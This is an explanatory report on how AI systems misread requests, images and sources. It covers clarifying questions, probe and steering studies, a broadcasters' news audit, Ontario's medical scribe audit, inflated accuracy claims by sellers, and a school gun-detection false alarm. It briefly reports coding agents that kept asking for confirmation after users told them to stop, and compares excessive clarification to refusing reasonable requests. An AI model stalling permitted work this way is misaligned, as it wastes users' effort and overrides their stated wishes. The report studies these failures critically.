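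Misreadings thus make up roughly a quarter to a third of complaints, though not of requests, in two very different groups of users. The coding figures imply about one visible misreading for every five sessions, and a session can contain many requests. The data leave out mistakes that developers silently fixed or never noticed.

Counting every objection as a misreading, on the other hand, would give too high a figure. Tang and colleagues report that *SWE-chat* (2026), one of their two sources of logs, found that users push back in 41 per cent of turns. But *SWE-chat* counts supplying missing information as pushback, and that may be an ordinary part of working out what to build.

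### When a question is worth asking

If assistants so often guess wrongly, one remedy would be to make them ask more. Whether a particular question is worthwhile depends on how likely the best guess is to be right (p), how much a wrong guess would cost (L) and how much the question costs (c). The assistant should ask if

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the assistant has an 80 per cent chance of guessing the right route to Paris, and the wrong route would add ten minutes to the drive. Guessing then wastes two minutes on average, so it is worth asking a question that takes 15 seconds. If the assistant is equally likely to guess the right fan setting, and the driver can correct a wrong guess in five seconds, guessing wastes one second on average and the assistant should just act.

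When coding agents guess wrong, the harm is usually minor. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5 per cent of the episodes they studied wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage to a system. But a wrong guess can do enormous harm when an agent can delete files, so a rule about when to ask should depend on the action as well as the wording of the request.

Users notice when an assistant asks too many questions. Tang and colleagues describe developers who had to repeat an instruction to stop asking for confirmation because the agent kept asking. Jeong and colleagues list excessive clarification among the ways an assistant puts people off, in the same category as refusing a reasonable request. A test made up only of requests that need a question would give full marks to an assistant that always asks, much as trick questions reward a model that applies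 a constraint everywhere. *CAR-bench* avoids this problem by including ambiguities that the assistant can resolve by itself. But looking things up also takes time. GPT-5 needed about 23 seconds for each step in the simulated car, which is a long wait for someone who is driving.

None of these studies measured how often people want an assistant to ask clarifying questions. The closest evidence is *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in which 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either asked such questions or didn't. People were more satisfied when it asked, and felt that it understood them better. The developers who objected to questions were mostly supervising an agent's work, whereas these participants were describing their own preferences, so the kind of task may matter more than the number of questions.

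The clarifying questions also led participants to spend less time checking the assistant's answers and to accept more of them unchanged, including answers that broke a condition the participants had stated outright. Participants were more likely to accept an error if it concerned the part of the decision that a question had addressed. For example, an assistant might ask what kind of food someone likes and then suggest a restaurant that serves it but exceeds their stated budget. The diner remembers being asked about the restaurant, sees the right kind of food and may not check the price.

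## Measurements inside models that misread

When an assistant suggests a restaurant that exceeds someone's stated budget, it may have lost track of the budget, or it may have kept track of it but chosen by type of food. Tests that compare only inputs and outputs usually can't distinguish these explanations. With an open model, researchers can record its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and look for the budget there.

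### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a vision-language model registers that two circles overlap. They give it many pictures of circles, some overlapping and some not, and record the activations at one layer. They then train the probe to predict from those numbers whether the circles overlap, and test it on new pictures. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes

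p(overlap) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The model itself does not change.

If the probe is right 99 per cent of the time, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. A probe could probably also tell whether the circles are red or blue, even though their colour has no bearing on the question. To find out whether information affects the answer, researchers have to change the activations. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another. In steering, they add a fixed set of numbers to the activations to push them towards one reading.

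A probe can also learn to solve the task itself, using raw information that the model never organised. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which looks for visual structure inside language models, checks for this by retraining its probes on a model with random weights. If a probe does about as well there, its score on the trained model is little evidence of what that model learned. Other controls shuffle the labels or give a classifier only the words of the prompt.

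### Overlapping circles and crossing lines

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) is an early paper that used probes on misread pictures. Its test, BlindTest, has seven tasks built from simple shapes. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58 per cent, while random guessing would score 24 per cent. They averaged 87 per cent on judging whether two circles overlap or touch, 57 per cent on counting how often two lines cross, and 39 per cent on counting the circles in a figure like the Olympic logo. The researchers expected humans to score 100 per cent but did not measure this.

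Some of these errors look like the ones models make about altered animals, when they give the familiar answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro counted correctly every time there were five circles and never when there were six. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that when it miscounted a figure with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74 per cent of the time. The Olympic logo has five rings, so the model may have scored perfectly on five circles without counting them.

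A later version of the paper adds probes of the image encoder. The probes were at least 99.47 per cent accurate on overlapping circles and crossing lines. The team concludes that the encoder holds enough information to solve BlindTest and that the language model fails to turn it into the right answer.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The probes covered only two of the seven tasks, and the commercial models already did well on one of them. The probes also came from two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5, rather than the four that averaged 58 per cent. And the team trained each probe on a single task, whereas the language model has to answer any question from the same vectors. The result still shows that, for these simple drawings, an encoder can preserve details that seem too fine for it. Most models also improved when the team put more space between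 the shapes or letters, so closeness matters, even though the probed encoders kept the information when the shapes were close together.

The newest models scored in the paper, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QVQ-Preview, are early reasoning models, and they did no better than ordinary models (71.59 against 72.75 per cent). GPT-6 Astra has since solved most of the line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench, so results from 2024 are a poor guide to what current models can do with lines.

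### Failing to recognise and failing to know

A model may recognise what is in a picture and still answer a question about it wrongly. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a perception error and an example of a knowledge error. In the first, a model shown Mukden Palace mistook it for the Forbidden City and so said it was in Beijing. In the second, the model recognised a pale tussock moth but gave the wrong native region for it.

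To sort such errors, the team first asked the model whether the picture showed a particular thing, once with the right name and three times with wrong ones. A model passed only if it said yes to the right name and no to the others, which random guessing would achieve one time in 16. If a model passed but answered the original question wrongly, the team asked that question again with the name included ("What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?").

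The test covered four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). Each range gives the lowest and highest results among them.

| Outcome (per cent of questions) | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reliably recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4 | 9.2–22.7 |
| Recognised it, but needed the name to answer correctly | 13.0–21.3 | 14.4–21.0 |
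| Recognised it, but was wrong even with the name | 50.7–63.8 | 36.8–37.7 |
| Correct (best model) | 20.8 | 34.9 |

Most errors therefore came from gaps in knowledge. The success rates are low partly because the team removed every question that any of the models could answer when shown a blank picture. Many of the remaining questions also need specialist knowledge, such as how to identify a pale tussock moth, so the shares don't apply to ordinary pictures.

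In the errors that disappeared once the question included the name, the model could confirm what the picture showed and could answer the question, but it did not connect the two. Earlier work that the team cites attributes this to the model identifying the subject at too late a layer to look up the fact. But confirming a name is easier than producing one, so a model that answers yes to "Is this a pale tussock moth?" may never have produced that name by itself.

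The team then trained probes to predict these outcomes before the model had written anything. The probes' scores depend on how common each outcome is, so each score has to be compared with its own chance level. The best probes averaged 86.7 at predicting whether the model recognises the subject, where chance was 74.5. They beat chance by much more when predicting whether the model would answer correctly after recognising it (62.7 against 29.6). They could barely distinguish a missing fact from one that the model could recall once it had the name (53.5 against 49.8).

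The highest score, 97.0 against a chance level of 31.4, is for telling unfamiliar subjects from ones the team had made unrecognisable by adding blur, noise or compression. A probe could score well here just by detecting the damage, because only the second group contained damaged pictures.

Acting on the predictions raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. The probes' predictions determined the remedy for each question, and GPT-5 applied it by repairing the picture, naming the subject, rewriting the question or supplying facts. Much of the improvement must come from GPT-5's knowledge, and supplying missing facts accounted for the largest share in most cases. The result supports matching the remedy to the type of error, but it doesn't show that the smaller models already had the answers.

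### Answers that may ignore the image

Models sometimes describe pictures they never received. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked whether a similar failure leaves traces when the model does receive the picture. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model said it could not answer without the image.

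The questions came from two medical tests and a college-level one, so they are further from daily life than most questions in the earlier sections. To stop a probe from relying on the topic, the team paraphrased each question four times and looked for cases where the wording changed the label. The two questions in each resulting pair shared an image and had nearly the same wording.

For two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, linear probes trained on these pairs scored between 57 and 75 per cent when they used the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer. Guessing would score 50 per cent. A classifier given only the text of the answers scored between 45 and 67 per cent, so wording explains part of the signal but probably not all of it. Probes that used the difference in activations between runs with and without the image scored up to 97 per cent, but the labels also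 come from comparing those runs, so a high score is much less surprising.

The main weakness is that the label "mirage-like" covers any answer that the image didn't change, even if the model used the image. Suppose a model guesses without an X-ray that there is no pneumonia, then examines the X-ray and correctly gives the same answer. The team would call that answer mirage-like. The probes therefore detect a wider group of answers than those where the model ignored the image.

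Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that two different processes produce these answers. In one, the model infers the answer from the question. In the other, it behaves as if it had an image that isn't there. They measured how much the question itself helps:

PHI = log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on the college-level test, so the question typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely. On a set of X-ray and scan questions, the average was −0.41, so the question made the right answer less likely. The probes also worked best on this set, where a model answering without the image can't rely on such clues. The team presents the two processes as a hypothesis because it did not change any activations to test them.

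### When a model represents a constraint but picks the wrong action

The car wash error raises the same question about text. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, probed two open models on CORE-100, the paired scenarios in which, for instance, a couch becomes a lamp. On scenarios left out of their training, the probes detected whether the hidden constraint applied with 94.5 per cent accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B.

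A probe's high average accuracy doesn't prove that the information was present in the model when it failed. GPT-OSS-20B got about 24 per cent of the prompts with a constraint wrong, and its probe made about 24 errors on the 200 prompts of both versions, so both could have failed on the same prompts. Qwen3-14B failed on about 24 of 100 prompts, but its probe made only about 11 errors, so the probe must have been right on some of the prompts that the model got wrong. The probes may also have picked up on words such as "couch", and the main results don't include a comparison with a classifier given only the words.

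To test whether the information affects the answer, the team patched activations from a prompt that states the constraint into the matching prompt that leaves it unstated. In Qwen3-14B, the average score in favour of the right answer rose from 1.4 to 7.8. The score is on the same natural-log scale as in the test that varied the distance to the car wash, so odds of about 4 to 1 became about 2,400 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the score hardly moved (−0.07).

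The success with Qwen3-14B was measured as a change in average preference, which already favoured the right answer, and not as the number of wrong answers that became right. The same activations also had a side effect when patched into prompts without the constraint, where they reduced the odds in favour of the right answer from about 5 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

The failure with GPT-OSS-20B is hard to interpret. Stating the constraint in words raised the model's accuracy from 76.5 to 94.1 per cent, so it can act on the constraint. The patch changed one layer at one position, and the team acknowledges that the information may travel through other layers or positions.

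The paper's title overstates the result. It is more accurate to say that models use the constraint too weakly than that they ignore it. Both models answered about three quarters of the constrained prompts correctly, and in the distance test, needing the car shifted models' preferences, but often by too little.

Li, Krishnan and Padman also tried four kinds of prompt on ten models. The prompts raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points when the constraint applied and lowered it by roughly 40 to 50 points when it didn't. The size of that drop is doubtful, because similar prompts mostly had much smaller effects in the later test with fixed answer options. An AI model also graded these free-form answers, so part of the apparent drop may come from the kind of grading error that the same researchers later found.

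### Feedback that nobody wanted

People sometimes share something they made because they are proud of it, and the assistant replies with offers to improve it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether the model in such cases has missed what the person wants. In each pair of messages, someone shares the same object, such as a birdhouse, and ends with the same words. The sentence before those words expresses pride in one message and asks for blunt criticism in the other.

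Kwon, an independent researcher, recorded the activations just before the reply. In all six open models, a probe separated the two wishes perfectly, even on wordings absent from its training data. A classifier based only on which words occurred did no better than chance. When the context merely implied the wish, such as by saying the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, the probes still scored 87 to 95 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the word-based classifier.

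The replies reflected the wish less reliably. When people only wanted appreciation, three of the models left out unrequested feedback in 82 to 93 per cent of replies, but the other three in only 57 to 65 per cent. Because the probes made no errors, the information must have been present in the models even when their replies included unrequested feedback.

Steering those three models towards the wish for appreciation raised their rates to between 85 and 98 per cent. But when someone asked for blunt criticism, steering also reduced the share of replies that gave any, from 77 to 7 per cent in one Qwen model, from 80 to 12 per cent in another, and from 68 to 42 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

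In the one model where Kwon compared them, a plain instruction worked about as well as steering (93 against 98 per cent). A vaguer instruction, to consider what the person was looking for, lowered the rate from 65 to 45 per cent. Steering also didn't work for every kind of wish. When the choice was between emotional support and practical help, random changes to the activations had as much effect as the change based on the probe.

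Unrequested feedback may not always be a misreading. A friend might admire the birdhouse and still mention a loose nail. Three people checked whether the replies offered feedback, but their checks don't show that people would agree the feedback was wrong.

### Which errors begin with perception

Kwon's experiment is the clearest case of a model that represents the right reading and acts on another, because the probe made no errors, the word-based control failed, and changing the activations changed the replies. The evidence from Qwen3-14B supports the same conclusion. BlindTest shows only that the information is still present after the encoder, not where the model later loses it. *Mirage Probes* provides weaker support, since its labels don't establish that the model had the right reading available.

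Other results suggest that some details never reach the language model in usable form. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) probed the image encoders of six vision-language models on 83 pictures that hardly affected one model's answers. The probes scored 86 to 91 per cent on matched pictures that did affect the answers, but did worse on these 83. The probes could evidently do the task, so the encoders seem to have captured less of what mattered in the 83 pictures.

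This is consistent with the near-perfect BlindTest probes. BlindTest uses a few shapes on a plain background, so a probe can easily learn where to find the answer. Photographs vary far more. The best candidates for a real failure to perceive are therefore pictures whose subject the model can't recognise even when offered the name, and pictures on which a well-tested probe also fails. Familiar answers about altered animals probably include both kinds of error, since directing more attention to the altered parts in *CounterCount* corrected only a few of those answers.

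If a detail never got through the encoder, the user may need to send a closer photograph. If the detail got through but the model doesn't use it, a better photograph won't help, though a specific instruction might.

The activations in BlindTest's probing experiment and the four 2026 studies all come from models much weaker than those most people use. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and in Kwon's sample the larger models mostly gave less unwanted feedback. The four studies are preprints, and the peer-reviewed version of BlindTest doesn't include the probing experiment. Outside researchers can't record activations in the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those models make some of the same errors, but the patching results for Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B suggest that the same wrong answer can have different causes.

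## Audits of assistants in use and of sellers' accuracy claims

Even when a model is closed, anyone can use the product built on it and check the answers. An audit here means a check of a product as customers get it, by someone other than the company that makes it. It covers everything between the question and the answer, including web search, the choice of sources and the default settings, most of which laboratory tests leave out. But an auditor usually can't tell which of these parts caused an error.

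### What the 45 per cent figure measures

The best-known audit of AI assistants in use is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

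Journalists then rated each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, and whether it separated opinion from fact, without knowing which assistant had produced it. They also checked whether the answer added a slant that readers would attribute to the broadcaster. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 answers to local ones.

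Forty-five per cent of the answers to the shared questions had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31 per cent), followed by problems with accuracy (20 per cent), missing context (14 per cent) and opinion presented as fact (6 per cent). The EBU headlined its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), with the claim that assistants misrepresent the news 45 per cent of the time. But an answer with no link to a source also counted towards the 45 per cent, even if everything in it was true.

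The counts in the report's appendix make it possible to separate these problems for each assistant.

| Answers with a significant problem (per cent) | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any problem | 37 | 36 | 30 | 76 | 45 |
| Sourcing | 15 | 24 | 15 | 72 | 31 |
| Factual accuracy, leaving out quotations | 18 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Broadcaster's own content reproduced inaccurately | 11 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
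| Opinion presented as fact | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Gemini had by far the worst total but the fewest significant factual errors. It often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. The researchers suspect that their prompt encouraged this, because it told the assistants to use that broadcaster's material where possible. The total for the other three assistants is about 34 per cent.

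The closest measure of misreading is the row about the broadcaster's own content, which covers 288 answers, or 11 per cent. Adding the 107 answers that presented an opinion from that content as fact raises the share to 15 per cent, if none of them are already among the 288. This estimate leaves out misreadings of other publishers' pages and includes claims that an assistant made up and credited to the broadcaster, which are hallucinations rather than misreadings. Still, 11 to 15 per cent is a much better guide than 45 per cent to how often these assistants misread a news source.

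### Misread sources, old facts and invented quotations

When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment, including a lewd joke, as if it were news reporting. Perplexity also treated a satirical column as a factual source when explaining why people hate Tesla. Copilot took a politician's praise of NATO from an interview and stated it as fact to Czech Radio.

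In an answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29 of them in detail. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86 per cent, whereas ChatGPT's answer implied 11 per cent. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's salute on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster and wrongly concluded that the broadcaster had said he did not give one.

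Assistants sometimes misread the question itself. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts were stuck in space, Gemini replied that none were currently stranded, called the idea a misconception and suggested that science fiction films might have confused the user. In fact, two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station, instead of the planned eight days, after a spacecraft malfunction.

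Other errors have different causes. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all named Francis as the current pope in late May 2025, although he had died in April. Such an error normally comes from outdated information, but Copilot also gave the date of his death in the same answer, so it evidently had the information and failed to use it. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave hallucinated quotations, attributed to a union and the city council, that the BBC could not find anywhere.

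Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. It may have understood every sentence of the article and ignored only the date. Most laboratory tests would miss this kind of error because researchers supply the text instead of having the model find it. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed assistants combining articles from different dates into one misleading account.

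### How questions and grading change the rate

The choice of questions has a large effect on an audit's result, even for the same assistants. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 48 per cent of the answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9 per cent of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The researchers did not choose questions for their difficulty, so their results are more relevant to ordinary use than scores from a benchmark screened for difficulty. But the results don't measure how often a typical user gets a bad answer, because each question counts equally however many people ask it, and the researchers kept the questions on which most of the broadcasters had published something.

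How answers are graded matters as much. The share with a problem rises from 45 to 81 per cent if minor problems count too. An answer is counted if it fails on any one criterion, so adding criteria can raise this share but not lower it.

Results also differed widely between broadcasters, with one finding significant problems in 26 per cent of the answers it rated and another in 67 per cent. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle found them in 53 per cent, according to its article *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers, so if the underlying rate were the same for all of them, chance alone would put nearly all the results between 36 and 54 per cent. Assistants may be weaker in some languages, or some journalists may have been stricter, but the study can't separate these explanations.

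The journalists were also judging how assistants treated the work of their own employers, which compete with assistants for readers. That doesn't make the ratings wrong, and project teams at each broadcaster checked whether there was clear evidence for every significant problem. But nobody had people answer the same questions from the same sources, so there is no human error rate for comparison.

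DW printed OpenAI's February 2025 reply to an earlier BBC study. The company said it helps ChatGPT's users discover good journalism through summaries, quotes and clear links, but it did not address the errors.

### Are the assistants improving?

That earlier study tested the same four assistants in December 2024, using only BBC journalists. Between the two rounds, the share of the BBC's answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent, and the share with serious confusion between opinion and fact fell from 12 to 3 per cent. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31 to 25 per cent. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that last drop could be due to chance.

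The rounds aren't entirely comparable. The first used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which would normally improve its results, but it probably also had more questions about fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants.

No one seems to have repeated the full study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still relies on the figures from October 2025. Those figures describe products that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are weak evidence of how well current assistants read the news.

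NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is a smaller and newer test. The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, to write 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time. They also did better than traditional search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. The broadcasters' study did not compare assistants with what people would otherwise use.

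The failure rates of about 25 per cent on loaded questions and 45 per cent on ordinary ones aren't comparable, because NPR looked at how answers handled the false story, not at whether they provided a link for every claim. A test that contains only false premises also can't show whether an assistant rejects true ones, as Gemini did with a premise about the astronauts.

### Summaries that claim too much

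Misreadings are easier to check for when the user supplies a single text and asks for a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the original. For example, if a study finds that a drug reduced pain in 80 adults over six weeks, a summary that says "the drug reduces pain" omits the number of patients, their age group and the time limit.

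Most of the ten models broadened conclusions even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three of them, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though they did better on most of the tests with short written questions. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not have continued.

Whether a broader conclusion counts as a misreading depends on the grader's standard. If the summary implies that the drug works for everyone, the original text is enough to show the error. But many people would describe the study to a friend in the same words, and the friend might not take them to cover children or long-term use. A grader who counts every dropped limit will therefore find far more errors than one who counts only those that could change what a reader does. Counting every dropped limit seems right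 when the reader is a patient deciding whether to take the drug.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. A company that builds software on a model can do this easily, but users of a chat app usually can't.

### From speech to medical notes

Speech-to-text software can introduce errors before any summary begins. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, found that about 1 per cent of the transcripts they got from OpenAI's Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. They judged 38 per cent of these inventions to be harmful, for instance because they added violence. The recordings were short, so the rate per conversation could be much higher. If a conversation consisted of 50 such recordings, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of an invention, about 40 per cent of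 conversations would contain at least one. The tests date from 2023, and newer software may do better.

An AI scribe goes further than transcription. It records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and produces a structured medical note. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had chosen 20 approved sellers of such systems. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, had sent every seller the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had compared the resulting notes with the recordings. They found errors in the notes from all 20:

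- Notes from 12 systems named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine systems made things up. Some added blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and one type of invention was the statement that there were "no masses found".
- Seventeen systems missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the recordings, and six did so in both.

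The wrong drugs are the errors most likely to be misreadings, while the blood tests are hallucinations. The evaluators saw only the finished notes, so it isn't clear whether a system got the drug's name wrong when transcribing or when writing the note.

These figures count systems rather than notes. If each seller submitted one note per recording, the 12 systems with a wrong drug produced between 12 and 24 faulty notes out of 40, or 30 to 60 per cent. The errors aren't independent, since all the systems heard the same two recordings. One unusual or badly pronounced drug name could have caused all 12. Two recordings are enough to show that approved products make serious errors, but far too few to estimate how often they do so in a clinic. The test also had no human baseline, such as notes by doctors or human scribes on the same recordings.

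However, the conditions favoured the sellers. They produced the notes on their own premises and only had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that a seller could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result.

The audit also found that accuracy counted for little in the buyer's scoring of sellers. It was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4 per cent, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30 per cent. The approved sellers averaged 12 of the 20 points for accuracy, but a seller could have scored zero and still reached the 371 points needed for approval.

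Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory and technical criteria together already gave them enough. It agreed to set minimum scores in future. 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026) reports that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision. Official guidelines tell doctors to review the notes, but the approved systems did not have to make doctors confirm that they had.

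Review probably works better for some of these errors than for others. A doctor who has just prescribed a drug has a good chance of noticing the wrong name. A missing remark about the patient's mental health is harder to spot, because nothing in the note looks wrong. Checking can also take hours, as journalists in the broadcasters' study reported for a single news answer, though a doctor who was present at the conversation needs much less time.

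Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, objected that the evaluation was several years old and that better systems had appeared since, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). "Several years" may be an exaggeration, because the arrangement with the sellers began in April 2025. But the tests were at least a year old when the audit appeared in May 2026, and the systems may well have improved since then. Doctors can't tell by how much unless someone repeats the tests.

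### Advertised accuracy and measured accuracy

Some sellers advertise a specific accuracy, which can be compared with test results. Workado, an American company, claimed that its detector could distinguish AI-written from human-written text with more than 98 per cent accuracy. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, although customers mostly submitted marketing texts. In testing, the detector was about 53 per cent accurate on non-academic text generated by AI.

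The case shows how a detector's high score on one kind of input can mislead customers who use it on another. A wrong verdict from a detector isn't a misreading as defined here, though, since people can't reliably agree on who wrote a text just by reading it.

An FTC official said that the detector "did no better than a coin toss". Whether that is right depends on what the test contained. If all the texts came from AI, 53 per cent is the share of AI texts that the detector caught, and the test did not measure how often it wrongly flagged human writing. A detector that caught 53 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human ones would be right 74 per cent of the time on an even mix, much better than a coin toss. In its press release, the agency describes the 53 per cent more broadly, as the accuracy on general-purpose content, and in that case the comparison may be fair. Either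 way, the result is far below the claimed 98 per cent.

Workado agreed to a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Under the terms the FTC published, the company may advertise the accuracy of its detectors only if it has competent and reliable evidence, and it must notify eligible customers of the settlement.

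A claim can also be so strong that hardly anyone could verify it. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. To support that with 95 per cent confidence, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. The result would also depend on what counts as severe. The Texas attorney general alleged that the advertised figures were probably inaccurate, and the company settled in September 2024 while denying any wrongdoing. The attorney general did not publish a measured error rate, so this case shows less than Workado's about how well the product worked.

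LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put about 200 questions to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and found hallucinations in 17 to 33 per cent of the answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. Some of these errors are therefore misreadings of real documents, but understanding them takes legal knowledge, so they are not misreadings of ordinary input.

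Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, based on how customers use its product, showed about 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers had included difficult questions and some with false premises, so both results could be right for the questions each side used. LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that the linked citations were genuine, not that the answers were perfect. An answer can cite a genuine case and still misstate what the court decided.

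## Reported incidents with cameras and software agents

Outsiders can't test the cameras that watch American schools for guns as easily as they can test a chatbot, so most of what the public knows about these systems' errors comes from incidents serious enough for someone to report. In the best documented one, a system mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun.

### What happened at Kenwood High School

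Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches footage from existing security cameras for objects resembling firearms. The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, bought it in 2023. The Baltimore Banner reported that the system cost $2.6 million for three years and covered 7,000 cameras, though the state's inspector general later put the number of cameras at 9,500. When the software rates a threat as likely enough, Omnilert's staff review the image and decide whether to forward it to the district's safety staff, who cancel or validate the alert. Police are supposed to respond only to validated alerts.

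Omnilert's marketing had emphasized speed more. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) describes a system that can identify potential firearms, verify the detections, lock doors and notify the police automatically. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that Omnilert has also claimed its software can tell guns from phones, hand tools and office objects. Neither claim includes a number that could be compared with a test result, as the FTC did with Workado's claim of 98 per cent.

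On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. The times below come from a statement by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), except the 7.21 dispatch time, which comes from the students' lawsuit.

- 7.04 pm: Omnilert sent an alert to school and police personnel.
- 7.05 to 7.06: Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed it and cancelled it.
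- 7.17: The principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, he called the local precinct.
- 7.21: The police sent officers.
- 7.23: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

According to the lawsuit, as summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars then pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. When they found no weapon, one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away.

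According to the school system's timeline, safety staff cancelled the alert about the Doritos bag 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, so the police were responding to a threat that officials had already ruled out. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reads as though staff cancelled the alert after the search.

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and several police officers. The claims include unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence. The students want damages and an order that stops the schools from using Omnilert until training and procedures improve. No court has ruled on the allegations.

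### Which errors were the machine's

The software reported a possible gun where there was none. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and wrote in November 2025 that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". According to The Baltimore Banner, the software reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an item near his hip that extended slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert's spokesperson had earlier blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it, which is compatible with the later explanation.

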